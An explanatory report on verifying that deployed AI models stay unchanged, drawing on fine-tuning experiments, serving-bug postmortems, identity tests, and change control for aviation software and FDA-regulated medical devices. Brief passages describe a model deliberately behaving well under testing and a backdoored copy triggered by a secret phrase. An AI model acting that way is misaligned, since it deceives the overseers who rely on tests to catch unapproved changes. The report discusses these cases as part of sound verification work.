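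A test that finds no change may have been too weak to detect one, so Kaplan also reports how large a change could have gone unnoticed. With reasoning on, the Qwen version trained on 75% harmful advice was within 3 points of the version trained on correct advice. This is good evidence that the two versions behave the same, but only in the setting Kaplan tested. With reasoning off, the same weights gave the safe answer 30 points less often than the version trained on correct advice.

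The choice of traits matters as much as the setting. In a preliminary run, Kaplan averaged seven traits and found no clear change after harmful training, although the score for declining extra resources had fallen by about 18 points. Testing a single trait can also miss a change. After training on correct advice alone, Llama declined extra resources about as often as before, but its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 points. A developer who had tested only whether it declined extra resources would have concluded that the two versions behaved the same.

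Kaplan changed two small models on purpose and did not test the providers' own updates or any closed model. The questions also looked like test questions, so a model that deliberately behaved well under testing could have passed. Readings of one unmodified model varied by up to 3 points across servers, so testers could not sensibly enforce a tolerance tighter than that.

### Retraining with a new seed

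A developer who loses a weight file, or wants to repeat a training run on new machines, may have to retrain with different random numbers. Kaplan did this on a small scale by repeating three fine-tunings with a new seed. After fully harmful training, the share of safe answers from Qwen with reasoning on fell by 12.1 points with one seed and 12.4 points with the other. The other pairs also agreed within the margin of error.

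The models' internal states agreed less well. Kaplan measured how far training had shifted each model's internal activity along directions associated with traits such as honesty. On some traits, models from two seeds differed by about a fifth of that shift. So the models may give matching answers to the questions asked but differ in ways that other questions would reveal.

Fine-tuning is also a mild case of retraining, because both runs start from the same trained model and adjust only a small set of added weights. Training from scratch leaves more room for differences. In the heart-rhythm study described earlier, models that differed only in their random starting weights had similar average scores but scored very differently on a rare arrhythmia, although the test contained few cases of it. There is little evidence of either kind about the largest language models, which cost too much to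 train twice.

### Pinned models that changed

Developers who want constant behavior usually pin a model by asking the provider for a particular fixed version. Huang (2026) pinned Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, a study of how the form of a question affects a model's moral verdicts. In August 2026, Huang compared 768 trials with matching ones from June.

| Measure | June | August |
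|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the model used extended thinking, at the same low-effort setting | 59% | 0% |
| Effect of the order of the answer options, thinking off (0 means none) | −0.176 | −0.091 |
| Effect of asking "oppose" instead of "approve", thinking off (0 means none) | −0.273 | −0.273 |
| Two dilemmas about veterinary medicine | Answered | Refused |

Huang could recover about 80% of June's volume of thinking by requesting maximum effort, but the model then used extended thinking in every trial instead of 59% of them, so this did not repeat the old experiment.

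One effect roughly halved while another stayed the same to three decimal places, so a single summary score could easily have hidden the change. According to Anthropic's documentation, which Huang quotes, the company does not update the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but the software that serves the model can change and cause "minor differences". Huang could not see the weights or identify the cause.

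The estimate for the order of the options is based on only 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons found a similar drop. Huang also reached the model through a command-line program that adds a little text of its own, including the date. Other models were more consistent. Two older Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time when Huang repeated identical prompts two to four weeks apart. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so 85.6% of the time over three to 14 days, though its answers also vary more from one run to the next.

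The evidence about a dated snapshot of GPT-4o is weaker. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) used the snapshot as a judge for a program that learned which of 11 prompting styles won the judge's approval. Liu measured how strongly the preferences learned on one type of task carried over to another, and counted values above 0.5 as strong. The average over eight runs was 1.176 in May 2026. In June, with the same snapshot and procedure, all eight runs gave exactly zero.

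Liu concludes that OpenAI must have silently updated the model. Eight runs are enough to rule out chance when the gap is this large, but not a fault in the experiment. Liu reached GPT-4o through a proxy, an outside service that passes requests on, and the proxy could have failed or substituted another model. The program may also have stopped learning from the judge's verdicts, which could explain the exact zeros in every run of a random procedure.

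On June 27 Liu ran the test five more times through a different service, and the strong effect returned, at 1.254. A silent update by OpenAI would explain this only if the company had reversed the update within weeks or the two services provided different versions of the model.

### Three serving faults in 2025

Developers can sometimes trace a change in behavior to a cause outside the weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and early September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* lists the models and hardware involved:

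- **Routing:** Anthropic's systems sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different length of input.
- **Corrupted output:** A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips affected Opus and Sonnet models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some answers contained odd characters or broken code.
- **Token selection:** A compiler error on TPUs disrupted the step that picks out the likeliest next tokens. It affected Haiku 3.5 for nearly two weeks.

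Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and that infrastructure bugs alone caused the complaints. If so, a hash of the weights would have stayed the same throughout.

According to Anthropic, the routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, and about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the fault had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The share of requests affected was much smaller on other platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

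A tester who sent 500 independent requests through Amazon at the peak would have had a 41% chance of missing the fault. On Google's cloud, the tester would have needed at least 750,000 requests for a 95% chance of encountering it once, and would still have had to recognize one poor answer among hundreds of thousands.

The routing was also "sticky", so once the wrong server had answered a user, it would probably answer the follow-up messages too. Some users got long runs of poor answers while others noticed nothing. Stickiness also means that requests in the same session are not independent trials. Someone who sends 3,000 requests in one session may be testing one server 3,000 times, and would learn little about the other servers from a clean result.

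### Testing whether two services run the same model

Several companies may offer the same open-weight model, and a customer may suspect that a cheaper service runs a compressed copy. Anyone who can run the published weights can check with a permutation test:

1. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a reference copy, with the same settings.
2. The tester measures how much the two sets of answers differ.
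3. A program pools the answers, deals them at random into two new sets, and measures the difference again. It repeats this thousands of times.
4. If random dealing rarely produces a difference as large as the real one, the two systems probably behave differently.

Suppose the service answers "yes" to a question 120 times out of 200 and the reference copy does so 96 times out of 200. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Detecting a smaller gap takes many more answers. If the true rates were 50% and 52%, the tester would need about 9,800 answers from each system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

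A positive result does not show whether the service changed the weights, the prompt or the sampling settings. Customers of closed models have no reference copy and can only compare current answers with older ones, as Huang did.

Karim's whole-number arithmetic allows a more exact check. If every machine produces the same bits from the same weights and input, a customer can repeat a sample of requests elsewhere and compare hashes. Karim split a model with 107 billion weights across three machines and got the same hash as on a single machine. The customer needs the weights and enough computing power to run them, and the method does not yet guarantee that a dishonest server will be caught. Karim does not claim that the method is faster than ordinary software, so companies that serve models at scale have little commercial reason to switch.

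### Which identity a freeze should require

Requiring identical weights covers every input, including those nobody thought to test. If someone trained a copy of a model to behave normally unless a prompt contained a secret phrase, three million ordinary trials would probably not reveal the change, but the copy's hash would differ from the original's. The hash check also works on a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. There is also nothing to argue about, because nobody has to choose the questions, the judge or the tolerance.

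Requiring identical behavior makes sense because a model affects people through its behavior. In August 2025, Claude wrote broken code even though its weights met the requirement to be identical. A rule requiring identical weights would also forbid Karim's conversion, although the converted model made nearly all the same choices, and it could prevent a developer from moving a model to new chips that need the weights in another format. A rule about behavior permits such changes and also covers prompts, memory and serving software. Its weakness is that someone has to choose what to test, and a careful test can pass a badly changed model because one setting was on, as Kaplan's Qwen shows.

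A freeze meant to stop unapproved changes should require the weights, the system prompt, the serving software and any other fixed files to stay bit-for-bit identical. Behavioral tests should also run on the servers that users reach, to catch faults that comparing files would miss. These tests are the only check available for the parts of the system around the model that have to keep changing, such as memory and retrieved documents.

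When a frozen file does have to change, behavioral tests can help show whether the replacement is close enough. The replacement should be compared with the version that was originally approved, which must therefore be kept in working order. Suppose the tolerance is 5 points and each of ten updates lowers the rate at which a model refuses harmful requests by 4 points. Every update passes a comparison with the one before it, and the rate ends up 40 points lower. If each update were compared with the original, the second would fail because the rate would already be 8 points lower.

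## Change control in certified aircraft software

When a developer has to replace a frozen file, somebody must decide whether to accept the replacement and on what evidence. Aircraft makers have followed detailed change-control rules for flight software since the 1980s, and aviation authorities can ground every aircraft that carries a faulty version.

The main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, completed in December 2011. Pothon (2012), in *DO-178C/ED-12C versus DO-178B/ED-12B*, describes how a joint committee revised the 1992 edition while trying not to make compliance harder. Authorities accept the standard as one way of showing that software meets the law, and makers rarely choose another.

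### Levels A to E

Engineers first work out the worst thing that could happen if a program failed, and this determines the program's level.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: probable loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | 5 |
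| D | Minor: some inconvenience or extra work | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

An objective is a result that the maker must support with evidence, for example that the code follows the design. An independent check is one done by someone other than the author. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025) gives flight control computers as a typical Level A case.

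Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but one of them is expensive. Testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a warning sounds if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is either low or slow. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Gear up | Low | Slow | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
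| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows differ only in the gear and give different results, so the gear matters. The other rows show the same for height and speed. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations and needs at least 11 tests.

DO-178C regulates how people develop aircraft software because nobody can test it long enough to show that it is safe enough. Regulators want fewer than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or roughly 342,000 years on one machine.

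### One small change

Suppose the gear warning sometimes sounds falsely because the height reading briefly drops out. Engineers want the low reading to last two seconds instead of one before the warning sounds. In the code, this means changing a 1 to a 2.

1. An engineer files a problem report that describes the false warnings and lists the software versions that produce them.
2. Engineers write a change impact analysis. They have records that link each requirement to the code and tests for it, and they use these to find everything the change touches. Here the requirement specifies one second, and so do several tests. The engineers also consider safety, because an aircraft descending at 700 feet a minute will lose nearly 12 more feet before the warning sounds.
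3. A change control board, with members from design, testing, safety and quality assurance, approves, rejects or postpones the change.
4. Engineers amend the requirement, the code and the tests. Other people review the work, and testers rerun every test that the analysis identified. They often rerun many more, because recompiling a program can move unrelated parts of it in memory or alter their timing.
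5. The maker records a new baseline, which is a fixed set of files that later changes start from, and gives the program a new part number. The old baseline goes into an archive.
6. The aviation authority approves the changed design, or employees of the maker do so with powers the authority has delegated to them.
7. A mechanic loads the program onto the aircraft and reads the part number back from the computer to confirm that the right version is there.

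The impact analysis is the main difference between this process and ordinary code review. A 2003 order from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists ten things to examine, including memory and timing margins, the flow of data between components, and the tools that build the program. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) shows that DO-178C has separate records for the software's files and for the environment that produced them. Makers can use these records to rebuild an old version years later, much as Debian's rebuilders use .buildinfo files.

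During loading, the aircraft's computer usually checks the software file with a cyclic redundancy check, a short value computed from the file's contents. A 32-bit check misses random damage about once in 4.3 billion cases. It is easy to forge, unlike a secure hash, so it does not protect against an attacker. Some newer aircraft, such as the Boeing 787, also check digital signatures.

### Two control categories

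DO-178C divides a project's records into two control categories. Records in control category 1 go through the full change control process, which includes problem reports, baselines, a review of each change and a formal release. For records in control category 2, the developer must identify each version, protect it from unauthorized changes and keep it, but can replace it without a review.

The requirements and the finished program belong to category 1. Test results belong to category 2 at every level, which makes sense because a test result describes something that has already happened, and running the test again creates a new record without changing the old one. Test procedures belong to category 1 at Levels A and B and to category 2 below that. According to Pothon, the 2011 revision corrected an error in the older edition, which had put the design description of a Level C program in category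 2 although it was part of the approved design.

### Settings files

The revision also introduced the parameter data item, a file of settings or tables that changes how a program behaves without changing the program. Examples are the limits for a particular engine and a table of the functions an airline has bought. Makers must assign such a file the same level as the software that reads it. They may verify it separately from the program only if they have shown that the program handles every permitted file correctly and malformed files safely. Otherwise they must test the program and the file together, and do so again whenever the file changes.

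CrowdStrike would probably have failed this test in July 2024, because it had never shown that its sensor could handle a rule with 21 fields. Under DO-178C, a maker could not avoid the tests by calling the rules configuration data.

Missing settings can be as dangerous as wrong ones. In May 2015 an Airbus A400M military transport crashed near Seville on a test flight, killing four of the six people on board. Reuters reported that workers installing software had accidentally erased data that the control computers of three engines needed to interpret their sensors. The programs were still installed, but the engines stopped responding normally soon after takeoff.

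Some data has to change too often for this treatment. Airlines replace their navigation databases every 28 days because airports and routes change, and a separate standard governs how suppliers process that data. A learned model's weights also control how fixed code behaves, and regulators are still working out how to treat them in aircraft.

### Minor, major and significant changes

A type certificate is the legal approval of an aircraft's design. US regulations class a change to that design as minor if it has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that bears on the aircraft's fitness to fly. Every other change is major, and the maker must submit data and analyses to the FAA to support it. European rules make nearly the same distinction. Correcting a spelling mistake in a maintenance message would be minor, while a change to when a warning sounds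 could well be major.

A separate rule, the changed product rule, keeps a maker from extending an old design through many changes over a long time without ever meeting newer safety requirements. A modified aircraft must meet the requirements in force when the maker applies for approval of the change. The maker may use older requirements if the change is not significant, if it does not affect the part of the aircraft in question, or if meeting the newer requirement would be impractical or add little to safety. A change is significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold.

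The maker's own account of a change matters a great deal, because a small change costs less to approve and the maker usually knows far more about the change than the regulator does.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing certified the 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967. The FAA allowed some of the aircraft's systems to meet older requirements, including those for how the cockpit alerts pilots to faults. The *Seattle Times* reported in 2019 that Boeing had estimated that fully meeting the newer alerting requirement would cost more than $10 billion.

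The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. At first MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate repeatedly, and it relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

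Relying on one sensor was acceptable only if a false activation was not too dangerous. Boeing had classed a false activation in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognize and counteract it within about four seconds. The final report of the US House transportation committee (2020) found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2019 that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to the several alerts that a failed sensor would set off at once.

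On October 29, 2018, a sensor on a Lion Air MAX read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed. Boeing was still preparing a correction when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in similar circumstances on March 10, 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people.

The software involved in the Boeing 737 Max crashes did what its requirements specified, though CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* attributes the crashes to "defective software". DO-178C covers whether a program meets its requirements and how carefully people checked it. It relies on a separate safety assessment to judge how dangerous a failure would be. If that judgment is wrong, engineers can follow every step and still produce a dangerous program.

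Change control also failed when Boeing expanded MCAS in 2016. The US transportation department's inspector general reported in June 2020 that Boeing had not sent certification documents describing the expansion to the FAA. The FAA's flight test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided what training pilots needed did not. In 2019, a panel from NASA and ten aviation authorities recommended that regulators evaluate how every change affects the whole aircraft, because information about MCAS had reached separate groups in fragments.

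Boeing had reasons to describe the change as small. According to the House committee, Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training. Minutes of a 2013 meeting record Boeing staff worrying that calling MCAS a new function might lead to more certification work and training.

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, activates only once per event and leaves pilots enough control to override it. Boeing had by then estimated its costs at about $18.6 billion, mostly from compensating airlines and slowing production.

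### The A320 recall of November 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in clear weather when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot corrected it after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA. *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), a reprint of the NTSB's account, reports that the plane lost about 100 feet of altitude. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries.

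The French investigators thought the drop probably happened while control was passing from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to another. These computers move the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Airbus found that software version L104 left the computer vulnerable to data corruption from radiation during solar flares. In the worst case, a false command could have overstressed the airframe.

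Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (November 28, 2025) told airlines to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, made this compulsory the same day, and so did the FAA. Airlines could still fly an affected aircraft up to three times without passengers to reach a workshop.

Airbus (2025) reported on December 1 that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft still needed the change, so more than 98% had been updated or found not to need it within three days. American Airlines had only four of its 209 affected aircraft left to update by November 29, according to Castanet's *Airlines work to fix software glitch on A320 aircraft*. Japan's All Nippon Airways canceled 65 flights that day.

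Change control made this speed possible because Airbus knew exactly which versions had the flaw and mechanics could identify them by part number. On computers that accept new software, L104 has the number 3945129118 and L103+ has 3945129117. Under the alert, mechanics read the number from both computers, load the older L103+ onto them one at a time, and read each number again. Airbus estimated three hours of work per aircraft.

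The older version was also still available as an approved part, so Airbus did not have to write, test and certify a correction, which could have taken months. Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025) quotes industry sources as saying about two-thirds of the affected jets needed only this relatively brief reversion. Some others had older computers that could not take new software, so mechanics had to replace the hardware. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) says these were older-generation aircraft.

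Airbus also approved the technical instructions itself, under authority EASA had already delegated to it. The FAA required US airlines to follow the European instructions instead of writing its own, and it skipped the usual public comment period. Delegation helped here, but with the MAX it had left the regulator poorly informed.

Returning to L103+ had drawbacks. Airlines may have given up an improvement, since the alert links L104 to an Airbus program called "Safety Beyond Standard". They also had to amend their flight manuals. The parts catalog restricted which versions mechanics could exchange, and Airbus told them to disregard those restrictions until it could publish new ones. Apple's servers similarly block iPhones from returning to older versions, and in an emergency someone may need the authority to lift such a block.

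The permanent rule took much longer than the emergency one. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July after public comment, still bans L104 from the affected aircraft but allows later approved versions. L104 had passed the whole certification process, which missed the problem behind the recall even though DO-178C, the 2011 revision of the standard, had added radiation-induced errors to its topics. The cause of the JetBlue incident was not yet settled when the NTSB published its account in January 2026, and the NTSB and EASA both described the computer only as a possible contributing factor.

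### The accident record

Investigators do not appear to have traced any fatal airliner crash to certified code that failed to meet its requirements. The serious cases mostly involve requirements that were wrong, as with MCAS. Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, has long argued that most software accidents involve flawed requirements.

A similar fault made a Qantas Airbus A330 pitch down twice off Western Australia in October 2008, injuring at least 119 people, 12 of them seriously. One of the aircraft's sensor units began sending brief false readings, and the flight control software's rule for ignoring them failed if two arrived 1.2 seconds apart. Australia's accident investigators knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model.

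This is a very good record, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to change control. Airliners also have duplicate computers, trained crews and decades of lessons from earlier accidents, and there is no comparison group of airliners with uncontrolled software.

### Costs, and why makers bundle changes

For the A320 recall, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates that about 550 of 2,007 US aircraft might need the change, at $255 of labor each, or $140,250 in total. The FAA had no figures for parts, and the total leaves out canceled flights.

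Even a small change to certified aircraft software is expensive, because much of the verification and approval work is the same whether the maker changes one line or a hundred. Suppose each release costs $1 million plus $50,000 for every change in it. A release with one change costs $1.05 million, but 20 changes released together cost $100,000 each. Makers therefore save up changes and release them together. But a large release is more likely to contain a fault. If each change has a 2% chance of introducing one, a release with 30 changes has a 45% chance of containing at least one.

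Airlines then have to accept or refuse the whole package. The 737 MAX's flight management software, which helps pilots follow a planned route, is a current example. *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that US airlines have avoided the latest version for years because of its glitches and still use one from nearly a decade ago. One glitch can switch off automatic control of the aircraft's planned descent path after an abandoned landing. According to CBS News, Boeing first heard of it in November 2024, and its first notice to airlines promised a correction sometime in 2028.

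Southwest and United told Boeing they would not accept new aircraft with that version. Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* reports that Boeing returned to older software to keep delivering aircraft. On October 2, 2026, the FAA decided that the glitch was not a safety risk, because pilots keep full control and get clear indications. That may be right, but a four-year wait for a correction is a drawback of the system. Boeing says it is trying to shorten the wait.

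Makers can also postpone repairs by certifying software with known problems, as long as they list them. Some submitted long lists of unclassified faults, so EASA in 2020 and the FAA in 2022 issued guidance on classifying each open problem and telling everyone it might affect.

Developers may be able to work in smaller steps without giving up the evidence. Umer compared two Level A projects at one company, one developed in a single long sequence of stages and the other in short cycles. The short-cycle project needed 76% less effort per requirement and had less than half as many defects for its size. But the team had to repeat verification work in every cycle, and Umer recommends more automation to reduce the repetition. Umer also designed the short-cycle method, and a comparison of only two projects cannot separate its effect from differences in staff or experience.

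### Approval in ordinary software

Companies that run websites and business software have often required a manager or an outside board to approve each change. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim tested whether this works, using more than 23,000 survey responses from over 2,000 organizations.

In survey responses, teams that needed outside approval released changes less often, took longer to get them to users and recovered more slowly from failures, and their share of failed changes was no lower. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better. DORA's 2019 report found that organizations with heavyweight approval were 2.6 times as likely to be among the lowest performers, and again found no sign of fewer failures.

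These are correlations in survey answers from people who chose to take part. A company with fragile software may add an approval board because it has had failures, and it could still look no better than others even if the board reduced them. The finding is plausible, though, because an outside board usually sees a summary of the change, has little time for each one, and knows the code less well than the people who wrote it.

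Aviation's experience is consistent with this, partly because "approval" covers different activities. The boards in DORA's surveys mostly decide whether to permit a change. Under DO-178C, the board's decision is one step among many, and most of the protection comes from impact analysis, repeated tests and an independent check of the work itself. That check resembles the peer review that DORA recommends. The FAA's approval of MCAS looks more like the decisions of the boards in the surveys, because the officials who signed it lacked a full account of what had changed.

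The two fields also count different failures. Suppose an online shop makes ten changes a day, 5% of them fail, and its engineers reverse each failure in ten minutes. The shop has about five minutes of trouble a day, and delaying every change by a week would do more harm than good. A faulty change to an aircraft's software may cause a crash before anyone can reverse it. DORA's surveys measure the share of changes that go wrong, not how bad the worst one is, so they could not detect whether outside approval prevents one disaster in a million changes.

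Some ordinary software resembles aircraft software in that reversing a change does not undo the damage, as Knight Capital and CrowdStrike found. Such systems lack the fast recovery that makes light approval safe elsewhere. DORA's advice to release changes in small batches still applies to them, though of all DORA's advice it is the hardest for certified aircraft makers to follow.

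## Rules for changing learned models in aviation and medicine

Aviation's change control relies on engineers knowing what a change will affect. In the gear-warning example, they could follow records from the one-second requirement to the code and tests that depended on it. Nobody can do this with a trained network, so aviation bodies are developing other kinds of evidence. The first standard they are drafting covers only models that stop learning before they enter service. US medical regulators faced a similar problem with models that read scans and monitor patients, and they let makers get some updates approved in advance.

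### Why tracing fails for a trained network

Suppose engineers are building a camera system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft, and one requirement is to detect a small propeller plane two kilometers away in daylight. Reviewers of a hand-written program can find the code that meets this requirement, but in a neural network millions of weights produce every detection together, and usually none of them corresponds to propeller planes or to daylight. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), in *ARP6983 / ED-324*, slides on a standard the two bodies are drafting, point out that people cannot directly understand a learned model's design or trace its details back to what the function is supposed to do.

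Engineers can still trace the code that runs the network. That code is short and mostly multiplies and adds, so they could test every line, as DO-178C requires, without finding out whether the system recognizes a propeller plane.

Retraining also makes a change impact analysis much less useful. Changing a 1 to a 2 in the gear warning didn't affect the rest of the program, but training the camera system on 10,000 new pictures of gliders may shift nearly every weight slightly. The system could get better at gliders and worse at helicopters. The engineers have no records that would justify skipping any test, so they have to repeat them all.

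### Evidence from data and testing

EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean worked out a replacement in two joint projects, using a camera system like this one as an example. Engineers often draw aircraft development as a V, with the design steps going down one side and the matching checks coming up the other. EASA's version is a W, because it adds a second V for data and training. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps:

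1. Engineers write the system's requirements and assign some of them to the learned part.
2. They collect and label images for training, for choosing between models and for the final test.
3. They decide which types of model to try and how to score them.
4. They train the candidates and pick the best.
5. They run the chosen model on the test images, estimate how well it will do on images it has never seen, and pass its failures to the safety assessment.
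6. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer.
7. They check that the converted model is fast enough and has not lost accuracy.
8. Independent reviewers check that the data matched the requirements and that the team used it correctly.
9. Engineers test the whole system against its requirements in the traditional way.

The test images give a fair estimate only if engineers use them sparingly. Suppose 20 candidate models are each 90% accurate, and a team tests them all on the same 1,000 images. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 91.8%, so the team will overestimate the accuracy of the model it picks. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate the guarantee.

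Good test results also apply only to conditions like those in the test. The aircraft therefore needs a monitor that checks each camera image and flags any that differ too much from the training data, for example because of fog.

This process specifies what to measure but not how much evidence is enough. EASA started a research project, funded by the EU's Horizon Europe program, to find practical ways to show that data is representative, that a model will work on new inputs and that small disturbances will not disrupt it. The researchers tried their methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, collision avoidance for drones and inspection of aircraft from photographs, and reported in May 2024.

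### Models that learn before service and models that learn in it

The FAA's roadmap for AI separates "learned" models, which finish training before anyone uses them, from "learning" models, which keep adapting in operation. According to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), the FAA wants extra oversight for learning models, including monitoring while they run.

A learned model fits the existing rules fairly well, because its weights can have a part number like any other approved file. SAE International and EUROCAE treat a deployed model as software that is either qualified or not. A model that kept learning after deployment would not fit these rules. When Airbus recalled software version L104, mechanics could identify the affected aircraft by reading a number from the computer. If each aircraft had been learning from its own flights, no two would have had the same software,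 and the number would have identified only the version each one started with.

The draft standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, avoids the problem because its first issue covers only models that finish training before deployment. It is also limited to supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers. It stops at Level C, so it could not be used for a system whose failure might cause serious injuries or destroy the aircraft.

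The committee's reason for these limits is that the technology is new. The amount of testing required also supports them. Regulators want major (Level C) failures to occur less than about once per 100,000 flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 machines could complete in about four months. The same calculation for a catastrophic failure gave three billion hours.

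The standard also defines the unit that engineers must approve, a "machine learning constituent", as the model together with the data processing it needs to run. Changing how the software resizes camera images therefore changes the approved item, even if the weights stay the same. AI developers who freeze only the weights leave this data processing uncontrolled.

None of this was in force by late 2026. The committee began work in 2019. Its first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and its publication target slipped from June 2026 to the end of the year. In October, EUROCAE's page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft. A report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the FAA and EASA as still developing their guidance, and *Certification of AI-Based Aviation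 Systems* calls most such efforts exploratory.

### Locked medical models in changing hospitals

Medicine has much more experience with learned models than aviation. By June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorized more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on supervising medical AI after its release. Makers generally lock these models, so their weights stay fixed in use.

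A locked model can become less useful without changing. Suppose it catches 90% of patients who have a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, 69% of its warnings are correct. If the hospital starts using it on all arrivals, of whom 5% have the disease, only 32% are correct, even though the model's hash and its error rates for patients with and without the disease are the same. A new scanner may also cause the model to catch fewer than 90% of cases, because its images may look unlike those the model learned from.

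In a 2017 study, Sharon Davis and colleagues trained seven models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to predict sudden kidney injury, then ran them unchanged on the next nine years of patients. The models continued to rank patients by risk equally well, but they increasingly overestimated the risk, so a fixed alarm threshold would have produced a growing number of unnecessary alarms. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because the pandemic had changed its patients and the model was raising false alarms.

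Both cases concern models that read patient records, so neither shows how quickly software that reads scans loses accuracy when a hospital buys new machines. Regulators may not notice a gradual decline, because it is not a reportable event and, as *AEGIS* points out, FDA's adverse event database therefore cannot capture it.

### FDA's change control plans

US makers must generally file a new submission before they release a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress made an exception for changes that follow a plan FDA has already approved. FDA explained how to write one in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and the edition FDA reissued in August 2025 keeps the same three parts:

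- The description of modifications lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test.
- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with the pass marks set in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

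One of FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its maker wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms without missing many more emergencies. FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose that the authorized version catches 900 of 1,000 emergencies in the test data, and that the plan requires the maker to rule out a loss of 3 percentage points or more. The retrained model catches 20 emergencies that the old one missed, and misses 25 that the old one caught. The difference is

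(20 − 25) / 1,000 = −0.5 percentage points

with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.8 to +0.8. Even the worst end of that range is inside the 3-point margin. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the change is within the plan. The maker can update the label, tell users, record the change and release it without asking FDA again.

If retraining also enables the model to predict instability before it begins, the maker needs a new submission to advertise this ability. The plan did not list prediction as a change or say how to test it, so the new claim falls outside the plan even if the model catches as many emergencies as before.

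A maker can also depart from a plan by changing the method. In another of FDA's examples, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but cannot use the reference standard named in its protocol, so it must file again. Ignoring the plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA could have it seized.

In FDA's monitor example, the maker compares each new version with the original device, which prevents small losses from adding up over a series of updates. FDA will also consider plans that let the software update itself or let the model differ between hospitals to suit their patients. Two hospitals with the same product could then have different weights, as drifting servers have different settings, but the maker would have planned and recorded the differences.

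### A real update, and how few plans exist

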